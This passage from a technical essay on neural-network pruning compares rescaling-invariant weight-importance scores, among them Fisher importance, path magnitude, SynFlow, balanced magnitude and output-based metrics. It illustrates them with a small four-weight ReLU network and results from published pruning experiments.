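Fisher importance has two factors, the path magnitude and m_k. The path magnitude is invariant under rescaling and needs no data, while m_k depends only on the data. It is the average of x_k² over all inputs, counting those where x_k is not positive as zero. The earlier reversal of the Fisher ranking came entirely from the fall in m1, since the path magnitudes stayed at 6 and 4. Someone who wants to protect behaviour on rare inputs, or who has no data that represent how people will use the network, has a reason to use the path magnitude alone.

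In larger networks the two ingredients do not separate so neatly. With one output and Gaussian noise of variance 1, a weight's Fisher importance is the average of the square of

the sum, over active paths through the weight, of the path's product times the input it starts from

The data determine which products enter the sum, and products with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a unit receives x through a weight of 1 and passes its output to two other units, also through weights of 1. The weights from those two units to the output are 5 and −5. The network outputs zero on every input, so deleting the first weight doesn't change the output. That weight's Fisher importance is therefore zero whatever q is, although its path magnitude is 5 + 5 = 10.

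Fisher importance is at most the squared path magnitude times the average of max(1, the largest |x_j|)². So if the inputs are not huge, a weight with a tiny path magnitude is safe to delete by either standard. A large path magnitude does not guarantee high Fisher importance, as the cancelling example shows.

When a quantity is split into a part from the weights and a part from the data, the part from the weights can still change under rescaling. Lebeurrier and colleagues discuss such a split for the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another. The part from the weights, called the path kernel, has the entry u1² + v1² for the path through unit 1, which rises from 13 to 144.25 under the rescaling. Lebeurrier and colleagues use this dependence by choosing, before training, the rescaling that brings the path kernel closest to the identity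 matrix. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, this reached the usual accuracy in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data.

### Pruning ResNet-18 before and after rescaling

Gonon and colleagues tested path magnitude on a ResNet-18 trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. They removed the lowest-scoring 10% to 80% of the weights in one step, ranking the weights of all the convolutional layers and the final layer together. They then reset the surviving weights to their values after the fifth epoch of the original training and trained the pruned network for the remaining 85 epochs.

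In some runs they rescaled the trained network before scoring it. For each channel between the two convolutional layers in a ResNet-18 block, they randomly chose a factor of 1, 128 or 4,096, multiplied the channel's weights in the first layer by it, and divided the corresponding weights in the second layer by it. They also adjusted the batch normalization between the layers so that the network still computed the same function. They then reset the surviving weights to their early values, so the rescaling could affect the result only by changing which weights were removed.

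The unpruned network classified 67.7% of the test images correctly. The pruned networks reached these accuracies:

| Weights removed | Path magnitude, with or without rescaling | Weight magnitude | Weight magnitude after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

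After rescaling, pruning by weight magnitude did 5.7 percentage points worse when 40% of the weights were removed and 50.7 points worse at 80%. This is probably because weights divided by 128 or 4,096 fall to the bottom of the ranking regardless of their role in the network. If the rescaling covered every block, these weights make up roughly a third of the network, which would fit the pattern of almost no harm at 20% and clear harm at 40%.

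On the trained network without rescaling, path magnitude was slightly worse than weight magnitude at every level, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Gonon and colleagues used the standard training settings for magnitude pruning and did not tune them for either method, so such small gaps may mean little. They regard the accuracies as equal. Still, invariance brought no gain in accuracy unless the experimenters rescaled the weights themselves, perhaps because training had already settled the weights' relative scale.

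### SynFlow

In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) had earlier used path magnitude to prune networks at their random starting weights, to save the computation of training the full version. Their method, SynFlow, scores each weight by its share of the path norm, computed from absolute weights and an all-ones input. In a fully connected network without biases, this score is exactly the path magnitude.

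Their main concern was layer collapse, in which pruning removes every weight in a layer. When layers are connected in sequence, every path crosses each layer once, so each layer's scores add up to the path norm, which is 10 in the four-weight example. A layer with many weights therefore has a low average score, and pruning in a single step can remove the largest layer entirely. SynFlow prunes in 100 rounds and recomputes the scores each time. As a layer shrinks, its remaining weights take larger shares of the same total, which protects them from pruning. Tanaka and colleagues proved that this kind of pruning avoids layer collapse whenever possible, provided each round removes little enough.

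They compared SynFlow with random pruning, weight magnitude, and two methods that use gradients on training data, SNIP and GraSP, on 12 combinations of network and image dataset. SynFlow did best when fewer than about one weight in 30 remained. With milder pruning it was competitive, though SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better.

This is weaker evidence about individual weights than it seems. In a follow-up study, Jonathan Frankle and co-authors randomly shuffled SynFlow's selection of weights within each layer, and accuracy after training hardly changed. Tanaka and colleagues reply that the method was designed to avoid layer collapse, and that removing the highest-scoring weights instead of the lowest lowers accuracy immediately. Both points could be true even if SynFlow finds only how many weights each layer needs, not which ones. With random starting weights, there may be little else to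 find. The ResNet-18 experiment used a trained network, but it also retrained after pruning and did not include a shuffled selection for comparison, so a similar doubt applies.

Batch normalization complicates the claim that these scores need no data. If the layer recomputes its statistics for each batch, scaling a unit's incoming weights doesn't change the layer's output, so the SynFlow scores of those weights add up to zero. Since the scores can't be negative, each one is zero. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this by scoring the network with the stored statistics, and Gonon and colleagues likewise treat batch normalization as a fixed linear layer. In a trained network those statistics are averages over training images, so the score still depends on data, though computing it requires no more.

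### Products of attention matrices

The path framework does not cover attention. It requires the output to be a linear function of the input as long as the same units stay active, and attention violates this by multiplying queries by keys and passing the results through an exponential function. The framework also requires units whose output scales with their input. Gonon and colleagues note that the SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, fails this requirement, and SwiGLU layers use it in their gates. Many current language models fall outside the framework for both reasons.

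Attention also has invariants that need no data, the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. Any change of basis inside a head leaves them unchanged, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats them as the canonical description of a head. The order of the heads is also arbitrary, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains, but reordering them only relabels the products.

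Researchers already use these products to study what heads do. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists several such studies. One used the first-layer query–key matrices of GPT-2 small to explain how the model joins word fragments, without running it.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) tests how much a single number from the query–key product can predict. In models with rotary position embedding, the product that determines attention between two words depends on the distance between them. To compute the number, ρ, Bento takes the squared size of the change in this product when the distance goes from zero to Δ, divides it by the squared size of the product at distance zero, and averages the result over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model handles.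 A head with ρ = 0 ignores position at those distances on every input.

Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head acts as an induction head. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. They match content rather than position, so they should have low ρ. In four language models with 135 million to 7 billion weights, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads all ranked in the lowest 7% to 30% of heads by ρ, depending on the model.

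The weights alone therefore contain information about what a head does. But Bento describes ρ as a measure of "capacity, not usage", since a head that could respond to position may still ignore it on a given input. A head with low ρ is also not necessarily an induction head. Path magnitude similarly bounds how much a weight could affect the output, whereas Fisher importance estimates how much the weight does affect it on inputs from q.

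These quantities are also not invariant under every change that leaves attention the same. Adding a constant to all the scores that one word gives to the others doesn't affect attention, because the softmax that turns scores into proportions cancels it. Bento acknowledges that ρ can change under this shift, but argues that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, keeps the problem small.

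The products also describe whole heads rather than single weights. To score a single entry of W_Q, one can measure how much W_Q W_Kᵀ changes when that entry is set to zero. The size of the change is the entry's magnitude times the norm of the matching column of W_K, so multiplying one matrix by c and dividing the other by c does not change the score. A general change of basis does change it, because it mixes the columns. Kim's gradient-based score for products of two matrices has the same limit. It is invariant under every change of basis but cannot rank the individual coordinates inside the product.

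### The inputs behind the bound

The guarantee for path magnitude holds for every input, with a factor that depends only on the input's largest coordinate in absolute value. If no coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value, the factor is 1. Path magnitude therefore ranks weights by an upper bound on the worst damage over a box with equal sides. Choosing that box is also a choice of inputs, because it replaces an average over likely inputs with a maximum over all inputs in the box, including combinations that never occur in practice.

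The limit can be far above the real maximum. For example, the unit 3 ReLU(2x − 1000) is never active when x is between −1 and 1, so deleting its outgoing weight of 3 has no effect on the output over that range. The path magnitude of that weight is still 3 × 2 + 3 × 1000 = 3,006.

The gap is enormous in trained networks. Gonon and colleagues calculated a path norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a standard ResNet-18, and for deeper versions it was too large for single-precision arithmetic. They wanted to use the path norm to bound the difference between training error and test error, which would have required a value of about 10 or less. They also pruned a ResNet-18 by weight magnitude in repeated rounds with retraining. Each round reduced the path norm by a factor of roughly 3 to 10. The network was more accurate than the original for the first 11 rounds, even though the path norm fell by at least five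 orders of magnitude over those rounds.

A bound that is too high by the same factor for every weight would still rank them correctly, and the ResNet-18 accuracies suggest that the ranking is reasonable. But the excess can vary from weight to weight, as it does for the inactive unit, which can distort the ranking. Gonon and colleagues trace the looseness to the assumption that all the paths are active at once. Ideally, they write, the bound would weight the network's slopes in different regions by the probability that an input falls there. Their later paper on path magnitude lists bounds that hold on average over a given input distribution as future work. Both improvements would make the scores depend on q again.

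A change of units shows most directly that path magnitude depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose x1 in the four-weight example is a length in metres, and someone converts it to centimetres. Every value of x1 becomes 100 times larger, so u1 must fall from 2 to 0.02 for the network to give the same answers. The path magnitude of u1 and v1 falls from 6 to 0.06. If x2 stays in its old units, unit 2 still has path magnitude 4, and the ranking of the two units reverses. Fisher importance is unaffected, because m1 rises by a factor of 10,000 while the squared path magnitude falls by the same factor:

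0.06² × 10,000 m1 = 36 m1

The guarantee holds in both versions, but for different boxes. A box that allows one metre in the x1 direction allows only one centimetre after the conversion. ReLU rescaling does not include this change of units, because its rule sets the factors at the network's inputs to 1. But the units of an input are as arbitrary as the scale of a hidden unit, and changing them had the same effect on weight magnitude in the first section's house-price model.

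The choice of units matters less for photographs, where every input is a pixel intensity on a common scale, than for a table that mixes lengths, ages and incomes, which has no natural set of units. The usual remedy is to divide each input by its standard deviation, which removes the dependence on units. But a standard deviation describes how an input varies over a particular set of examples, so computing it requires choosing an input distribution.

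## The case for weight magnitude: training fixes the scale

Weight magnitude changes under rescaling, but a defender can reply that people prune networks as training leaves them, not after random rescaling. Training may end near the same point of an orbit each time. That would explain why magnitude did as well as path magnitude on ResNet-18 until the experimenters rescaled the weights.

Training can favour one point because, as *Path-SGD* (2015) points out, gradient descent is not itself invariant under rescaling.

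### Gradient descent keeps the balance it starts with

Take one ReLU unit. Let a be the list of its incoming weights, including its bias, and let b be the list of its outgoing weights. As in the four-weight example, the total of weight times gradient is the same on both sides of the unit. For the training loss L, this means

a · ∇_a L = b · ∇_b L

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. The squared norm |a|² then changes at the rate −2 a · ∇_a L, and |b|² at the rate −2 b · ∇_b L. These rates are equal, so |a|² − |b|² stays constant throughout training.

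Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for every hidden unit of a fully connected ReLU network and any differentiable loss. They also proved a version for whole layers of convolutional networks. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) showed that the known laws of this kind are complete, so the architecture guarantees no other conserved quantities under gradient flow.

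If the weights start tiny, the difference starts near zero and stays there while the norms grow. The trained unit is then nearly balanced, with incoming and outgoing weights of about equal norm. In the four-weight network the difference is 4 − 9 = −5 for unit 1 and 16 − 1 = 15 for unit 2, so gradient flow from tiny weights could not have produced these values. If it learned the same function with positive weights, it would end at u1 = v1 = √6 ≈ 2.45 and u2 = v2 = 2. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) trains networks by adding units one at a time and reports that the weights typically stayed nearly balanced, although on one task it rebalanced them after every round.

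The law also preserves any initial imbalance. A standard scheme draws each starting weight with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. A unit in a last hidden layer of 500 units that feeds 10 outputs then starts with an incoming squared norm of about 2 and an outgoing one of about 10 × 2/500 = 0.04. Gradient flow would keep this gap of about 1.96 throughout training. Du and colleagues call the gaps from common starting schemes small, which is accurate only if the trained norms are much larger than the gap.

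Real training takes finite steps, and these can reduce the gap. Suppose x1 is always 1 and the network's average error is e. The gradient is e v1 for u1 and e u1 for v1, so one step with learning rate η gives

new (u1² − v1²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (u1² − v1²)

The effect is tiny when η and e are small. It matters more at the "edge of stability", where the steps are large enough to make the weights oscillate. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, studied a model with one incoming and one outgoing weight. The oscillations moved the two weights towards balance but could stop before reaching it, because they end once the largest curvature of the loss falls to 2/η. With η = 0.1, that limit is 20. Unit 1 has a largest curvature of 13 as first written and 144.25 after the rescaling (with m1 = 1), so gradient descent could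 settle at the first version but not at the second. A finite learning rate therefore rules out the most lopsided members of an orbit but does not determine a unique one.

### Weight decay removes the rest

Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight at a rate of λ times its size. Under gradient flow with weight decay, |a|² − |b|² changes at the rate −2λ(|a|² − |b|²), whatever the data. After time t, the gap is therefore e^(−2λt) times its starting value, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps.

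Whether this balances a network in practice depends on the training settings. *Neural Mechanics* trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on the 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256. That is about 39,000 steps, so t is about 3,900. With λ = 0.0001, 46% of the starting gap would remain, and with λ five times larger, only 2% would. Finite steps add another term, which depends on the difference between the squared gradient norms on the two sides and can have either sign in a large network. The measured gaps followed the full formula almost exactly, and they decayed to zero when λ was large enough.

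Balance is also what one would expect from the quantity that weight decay penalises. Rescaling a unit by c changes its share of the total squared norm to

c²|a|² + |b|²/c²

This is smallest when c² = |b|/|a|, and both norms then equal √(|a||b|). For unit 1 the sum falls from 13 to 12, and for unit 2 from 17 to 8. (As *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) sets out, the bias counts towards the incoming norm.)

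In a deep network, one unit's outgoing weights are other units' incoming weights, so balancing one layer disturbs the next. Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019) proved in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* that repeatedly balancing the layers in turn still converges to the member of the orbit with the smallest total norm. This member, the balanced representative, is unique provided every hidden unit has at least one incoming and one outgoing connection. Computing it requires no data.

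### Magnitude at a fixed representative

The balanced representative of the four-weight network has weights √6, √6, 2 and 2, so magnitude ranks both weights of unit 1 above both weights of unit 2. Path magnitude gives the same order because its values, 6 and 4, are the squares of these magnitudes. Fisher importance also gives this order when m1 = m2 = 1.

The match is exact only because each unit has one weight on each side. Suppose one unit has an incoming weight of 2 and four outgoing weights of 1, and another has a single weight of 2.2 on each side. Both are balanced. Magnitude ranks the second unit's incoming weight higher (2.2 against 2), but path magnitude ranks the first unit's higher (8 against 4.84).

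Still, the example shows something general about the invariance argument. Every member of an orbit has the same balanced representative, so a score that first balances the network and then reads off magnitudes is invariant under rescaling. With one hidden layer, the score of an incoming weight a_i is

|a_i| × √(|b|/|a|)

For u1, this is 2 × √(3/2) = √6 before the rescaling and 0.5 × √(12/0.5) = √6 after it. The invariance argument is therefore an objection to magnitudes measured at an unspecified point of the orbit, but not to magnitude itself.

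Balancing is only one rule for choosing the point, though. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, define a family of rules with a parameter γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 every unit's incoming norm is 1, at γ = 1 every outgoing norm is 1, and γ = 0.5 gives the balanced representative. The four-weight network shows how much the choice matters:

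| Version | u1 | v1 | u2 | v2 | Two smallest weights | Units silenced by removing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | v2, u1 | both |
| γ = 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | u1, u2 | both |
| γ = 0.25 | 1.57 | 3.83 | 1.41 | 2.83 | u2, u1 | both |
| γ = 0.5 (balanced) | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2 | 2 | u2, v2 | unit 2 only |
| γ = 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | v1, v2 | both |

Each value of γ gives an invariant score, but only the balanced one removes two weights without silencing the whole network.

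Pal and Rai needed such a rule for the Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain a trained network should be. The method assumes in advance that all weights lie about equally close to zero, so its results depend on the weights' scale. When they randomly rescaled a classifier of clothing images 20 times without changing what it computed, the method's predicted probabilities differed by up to 0.26 between versions. Moving every version to the same representative first removed the differences. They then chose the γ whose resulting model best accounted for the training data. For the clothing classifier this was γ = 0.25, even though γ = 0.5 gave the smallest norm. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 it was γ = 0.5 in all three runs. So the smallest norm is not always the best choice even for this purpose, and choosing γ this way makes the result depend on an input distribution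 again.

Their results also suggest that training by itself brings some networks close to balance, but not all. In three ResNets, training had already left the last layer's scale close to the chosen representative, and moving to it changed almost nothing. The plain convolutional network was evidently some way from balance after training, because balancing it cut the calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.248 to 0.130. Pal and Rai describe relying on normalization or a particular weight decay to balance a network by accident as fragile, because a change of optimizer can undo the balance without anyone noticing.

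Other rules for fixing the scale serve other purposes. Stock and colleagues' theorem also covers norms that add absolute values instead of squares. With one hidden layer, magnitude at the representative that minimizes such a norm ranks the weights of any single unit exactly as path magnitude does. They also tried weighting the layers unequally, which selects another point. Lebeurrier and colleagues found that several natural criteria, such as the smallest weights, the smallest gradient and the lowest curvature, agree on toy examples but disagree in larger models. Their own criterion, based on the path kernel, selects the balanced version of the four-weight network. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, starting from their rescaling gave a test accuracy of 80%, against 77% for both the ordinary starting weights and Stock and colleagues' balancing. This is evidence about where to start training,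 but a good starting scale does not necessarily show which trained weights matter.

One can also build the choice of scale into training. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, added a penalty on the squared difference between the logarithms of each unit's two norms. In a small regression problem with 20 hidden units, the penalty kept training stable at a learning rate where ordinary training was unstable. But a strong penalty raised the validation error from 0.52 to 0.63, so forcing balance during training can change the function the network learns.

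### Normalization layers leave the norm to the optimizer

The defence is weaker for weights w that feed a normalization layer. Scaling them leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient g is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, each step adds η²|g|² to the squared norm, while weight decay removes about 2ηλ|w|². The two effects cancel when

|w|² = η|g|² / 2λ

The gradient g also shrinks as w grows. If its norm is G at |w| = 1, then |g| = G/|w|, and |w| settles where |w|⁴ = ηG²/(2λ). If G stays the same, making the learning rate η 16 times higher therefore doubles |w|.

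Under plain gradient descent with the same training settings, a layer has larger weights if the loss is more sensitive to their direction, so the norm carries some information about that sensitivity. But the norm also depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the length of training, so weights of 0.1 in two different layers may not matter equally.

The simplest correction is to remove the same fraction of weights from every layer, which avoids comparing layers but assumes that every layer has the same share of useless weights. Layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning (LAMP) is more flexible. It scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of all weights in the layer that are at least as large, including the weight itself. In a layer with weights 3, 2 and 1, the scores are 9/9 = 1, 4/13 = 0.31 and 1/14 = 0.07. Multiplying the whole layer by c leaves these scores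 unchanged. The largest weight in each layer always scores 1, so LAMP removes all lower-scoring weights in the network before it removes the last weight of any layer.

LAMP cancels a scale factor only if the whole layer shares it. In the four-weight network, rescaling only unit 1 lowers the score of u1 from 4/20 = 0.2 to 0.25/16.25 = 0.015. Batch normalization also gives each unit its own free scale factor, so an invariant version would have to divide each unit's weights by their norm before comparing them.

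### Adaptive optimizers and attention

The conservation law also assumes that weights move in proportion to their gradients. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its typical size. In the notation of *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025), the common variant AdamW makes the update

W ← W − η(M/√V + λW)

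where M is a running average of the gradient and V a running average of its square. The division rescales every entry separately, so the equality between a · ∇_a L and b · ∇_b L no longer makes the two squared norms change together. Suppose a unit has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, all starting near zero, and each gradient keeps its sign. Without weight decay, Adam moves all 101 weights at about the same speed. They reach a common size s, so the incoming norm is 10s and the outgoing norm is s.

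Weight decay does not necessarily restore the old balance. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) proves for simplified networks that AdamW's form of decay enforces different balance equations from those of gradient flow. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) finds that momentum, which moves weights along an average of recent gradients, removes almost all the conservation laws even without Adam's division. That may matter less in practice, since *Neural Mechanics* found in VGG-16 experiments that momentum at usual settings changes the speed of training more than its path.

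For normalized layers, AdamW may remove even the information that plain gradient descent leaves in the norm. If the entries of M/√V have the same typical size r in every layer, and updates are perpendicular to the weights, growth and decay cancel when the mean squared weight is ηr²/(2λ). This value is the same for every layer, regardless of the layer's importance. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) likewise describes weight decay as driving all normalized layers to the same ratio of gradient to weight. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) derives such a ratio for AdamW but not for the original Adam, which also divides the decay term by √V.

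This account may not fit every model. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 90 epochs with the effect of perpendicular updates on its weight norms removed. The relevant measurements hardly changed, so these updates apparently had little influence on the norms in that model.

Attention poses a different problem that balancing cannot solve. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis work with a product of two matrices, U Vᵀ, for which gradient flow conserves the whole matrix UᵀU − VᵀV. The query and key matrices enter attention through such a product, and weight decay drives the corresponding difference to zero as well. This fixes the relative scale of W_Q and W_K, and eight public checkpoints that Kim examined needed balancing factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. Their basis is still not fixed, because rotating the columns of both matrices in the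 same way changes neither the product nor the total norm, so the weight decay penalty is the same for every rotated version. Yet a row with entries 1 and 0 has an obvious weight to prune, while after a 45-degree rotation both entries are 0.71 and neither stands out.

### Changes of scale after training

Even if training ends at the balanced representative, the published file may contain a different one, because weights are often rescaled before they are stored at lower precision (quantization). When a channel has a few large weights, low-precision storage wastes most of the available values on a range that few weights use. Some tools therefore rescale adjacent layers until their weight ranges match. This equalizes the largest weights on the two sides of each channel instead of the norms, so it selects a different point of the orbit.

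Other tools rescale activations, the signals between layers. They divide a channel with unusually large activations by some factor and multiply the weights applied to that channel by the same factor. Those weights then have larger magnitudes because their inputs were large on the examples used to measure the activations. Magnitude in the rewritten model thus depends partly on data that whoever ranks the weights may never see. A third kind of tool mixes the weights together by rotating the internal signals before deleting rows and columns.

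Kim notes that compression pipelines routinely follow such a step with pruning, so the pruning score depends on the coordinates that step produced. Ranking by magnitude has the same problem. If the earlier step only rescaled the weights, balancing them again before ranking removes its effect. Kim tested this on gradient scores for attention heads. In all 14 pruning tests, balancing led to the same selection of heads from both versions of a model, but removing those heads could still damage the model's accuracy.

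## What invariance leaves undecided

Four scores pass the rescaling test but can still rank units differently: Fisher importance, the loss-sensitivity score, path magnitude, and magnitude at the balanced representative. In the four-weight network with m1 = 0.1 and m2 = 1, Fisher importance ranks unit 2 first, while path magnitude and balanced magnitude rank unit 1 first. Invariance therefore cannot be the reason to prefer one of these scores over the others. Kristiadi and colleagues go further, arguing that every metric on the weights gives invariant results if handled correctly, including the Euclidean metric behind weight magnitude.

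### Every metric survives a change of coordinates

Suppose someone describes the weights in new coordinates, and let C be the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones. A small change v in the weights then becomes Cv. A metric is a matrix G that gives v the squared length vᵀGv, and in the new coordinates it becomes C⁻ᵀGC⁻¹. The factors cancel:

(Cv)ᵀ (C⁻ᵀ G C⁻¹) (Cv) = vᵀ G v

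This works for any G. For the Euclidean metric, G is the identity matrix, so people usually leave it out of their formulas and then forget to transform it.

In the four-weight network, one could divide the recorded value of u1 by 4 and multiply that of v1 by 4, which gives 0.5 and 12 instead of 2 and 3. The Euclidean metric's entries for u1 and v1 then become 16 and 1/16, so the squared length of deleting u1 is 16 × 0.5² = 4 and that of deleting v1 is 12²/16 = 9. The square roots are 2 and 3, the original magnitudes.

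Kristiadi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to flatness. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight summed to about 1,532. Recording every weight at half its value raised the sum to 6,144, and doubling the recorded values instead lowered it to 384. A network trained with Adam had a sum of 1,930, so the choice of scale decides which of the two looks flatter. Multiplying the second derivatives by G⁻¹ removes this dependence on scale, provided G is transformed properly when the weights are rescaled, even if G starts as the identity.

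On this account, the Fisher metric is merely convenient. Standard software applies the chain rule to the network's outputs, so a Fisher matrix computed in new coordinates is already transformed correctly, whereas the identity matrix must be transformed by hand. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that invariance should not decide the choice of metric, and that the case for the Fisher metric should rest on its more distinctive properties, such as statistical efficiency.

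### Moving to another point

The reply to this argument uses a distinction that Kristiadi and colleagues draw between changes of coordinates, which they study, and symmetries, which they leave to future work. A change of coordinates describes the same weight setting with new numbers, so the formula for the network has to change too. When the new coordinates are u1 = 0.5 and v1 = 12, unit 1 computes (v1/4) ReLU(4 u1 x1). A rescaling symmetry keeps the formula v1 ReLU(u1 x1) and moves to a different weight setting, which in this example is also written (0.5, 12).

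The numbers are the same in both cases, but the metric is not. Under a symmetry the coordinates stay fixed, so the Euclidean metric is the identity at (2, 3) and still the identity at (0.5, 12). Deleting u1 now has a squared length of 0.25 instead of 4. To be invariant under symmetries, a metric must take matching values at different points:

G(θ) = D G(Dθ) D for every rescaling symmetry D

The identity matrix fails this condition because D² is not the identity. A metric that measures changes in the network's outputs satisfies it, because the outputs are the same at both points.

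Pruning usually involves the second situation. Someone who downloads a model gets a file of weights and runs it with standard code. A record of every rescaling since training would let them transform the Euclidean metric to match and recover the original magnitudes, but such records are rarely available.

The reply rules out the fixed Euclidean metric, but not every metric that ignores the outputs. We can construct another by starting with the identity at the balanced representative and carrying it to every other point of the orbit by the rule above. Its entries are 1.5 and 2/3 at (2, 3), and 24 and 1/24 at (0.5, 12). Deleting u1 or v1 has a squared length of 6 at both points, the square of the balanced magnitude √6. This metric needs no data and passes the test for symmetries. Its weakness, as in the previous section, is that balancing is only one of many rules for choosing the starting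 point.

It also matters which symmetries are required, because a score can be invariant under some rescalings and not others. In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) measure flatness by how unevenly the curvature of the loss is spread within one layer. They take the eigenvalues of the layer's second-derivative matrix and divide each by their sum. Multiplying the whole layer by c divides every eigenvalue by c², which cancels when they are divided by their sum. It doesn't cancel when units are rescaled by different factors. In the four-weight network with m1 = m2 = 1, and with x1 and x2 never positive together, the eigenvalues for u1 and u2 are 9 and 1, or 90% and 10% of the total. After unit 1 alone is rescaled by 1/4, they are 144 and 1, or 99.3% and 0.7%.

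### The family of output-based metrics

Suppose we accept that a metric should measure changes in the outputs. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on input x with respect to its weights. Kristiadi and colleagues take the following family from *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*:

B = the average over inputs of J(x)ᵀ A(x) J(x)

The matrix A(x) sets how much each change in the outputs counts. It may depend on the outputs and the data, but on the weights only through the outputs. Two rescaled versions of a network have the same outputs, so they have the same A(x), and the chain rule gives J(θ) = J(Dθ) D. Therefore B(θ) = D B(Dθ) D, and the squared weight times its diagonal entry in B is invariant for any such A and any distribution of inputs.

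For a classifier, the outputs in this formula are the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. If A is the identity, B measures the average squared distance between the old and new logits. If A has the entries p_i − p_i² on its diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere, where p_i is the probability of class i, then B is the Fisher matrix.

The second derivatives of the loss also pass the test, although they can serve as a metric only near a minimum, because elsewhere some may be negative and would give negative squared lengths. For the standard classification loss, their matrix equals the Fisher matrix plus a term that multiplies the prediction errors by the second derivatives of the logits. In an ordinary feedforward ReLU network, each logit changes linearly with any single weight as long as no unit switches on or off, so the extra term is zero on the diagonal. If both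 scores use the same inputs, the loss-sensitivity score in such a network is therefore half the Fisher importance, and these two members of the family rank single weights in the same order, though their rankings can differ in other architectures.

### Two invariant scores that disagree

Squared logit distance can disagree with the Fisher metric even in a tiny classifier. Suppose the four-weight network outputs the log-odds f of the answer "yes", so the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Half the inputs have x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the other half have x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. The log-odds are 6 on the first half and 4 on the second, so the probabilities of "yes" are 99.75% and 98.2%.

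With a single logit, the Fisher metric multiplies each squared change by p(1 − p), which is 0.0025 on the first half and 0.0177 on the second. Each weight in unit 1 has an importance of 36 × 0.5 = 18 by squared logit distance and 18 × 0.0025 = 0.044 by the Fisher metric. The table gives the scores for both units and the actual KL divergence after shrinking or deleting one weight.

| | A weight in unit 1 | A weight in unit 2 |
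|---|---|---|
| Importance by squared logit distance | 18 | 8 |
| Fisher importance | 0.044 | 0.141 |
| Average KL divergence after shrinking the weight by 1% | 0.0000023 | 0.0000072 |
| Average KL divergence after deleting the weight | 0.338 | 0.302 |

Both scores are invariant under rescaling, but they rank the units in opposite orders. For the 1% change, the Fisher metric correctly predicts the KL divergence. The network's predicted probability on the first half of the inputs is so close to 100% that a small change in the log-odds hardly moves it. Deletion is a large change that lowers the probability to 50% for either unit, and it does slightly more damage for unit 1. The order of the actual damage switches only after more than 90% of the weight is removed.

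The Fisher ranking sometimes predicts the damage from deletion better than squared logit distance does. If x1 is active on 40% of the inputs and x2 on the other 60%, deleting a weight in unit 2 does more damage than deleting one in unit 1 (0.36 against 0.27). The Fisher ranking correctly puts unit 2 first, while squared logit distance still puts unit 1 first (14.4 against 9.6).

The two metrics also measure the size of a change differently. Squared logit distance is the same for a drop in the log-odds from 6 to 4 as for a drop from 1 to −1, but KL divergence is about 43 times larger for the second drop. The first drop lowers the odds from about 403:1 to 55:1, while the second reverses which answer is likelier. Someone who uses the model only to pick the likelier answer would care about the second drop, but someone who needs to tell a one-in-400 risk from a one-in-55 risk may care about both.

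Invariance under rescaling does not settle this choice. The argument for the Fisher metric here is Chentsov's theorem, which requires that adding an irrelevant random detail to an outcome not change any lengths. Squared logit distance fails that requirement. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we first subtract the average logit. If the log-odds of the coin from the earlier example change by δ, the squared length is δ²/2 without the die roll and 2δ²/3 with it. The smooth f-divergences, which include the KL divergence, meet the requirement, and *Geometric approach to quantum statistical inference* (2020) shows that they all lead to the Fisher metric times a constant.

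### How much each input counts

Chentsov's theorem covers the outputs for one input at a time. A network with k possible inputs can be written as a table with k rows, each listing the output probabilities for one input. The theorem does not determine how to combine the rows.

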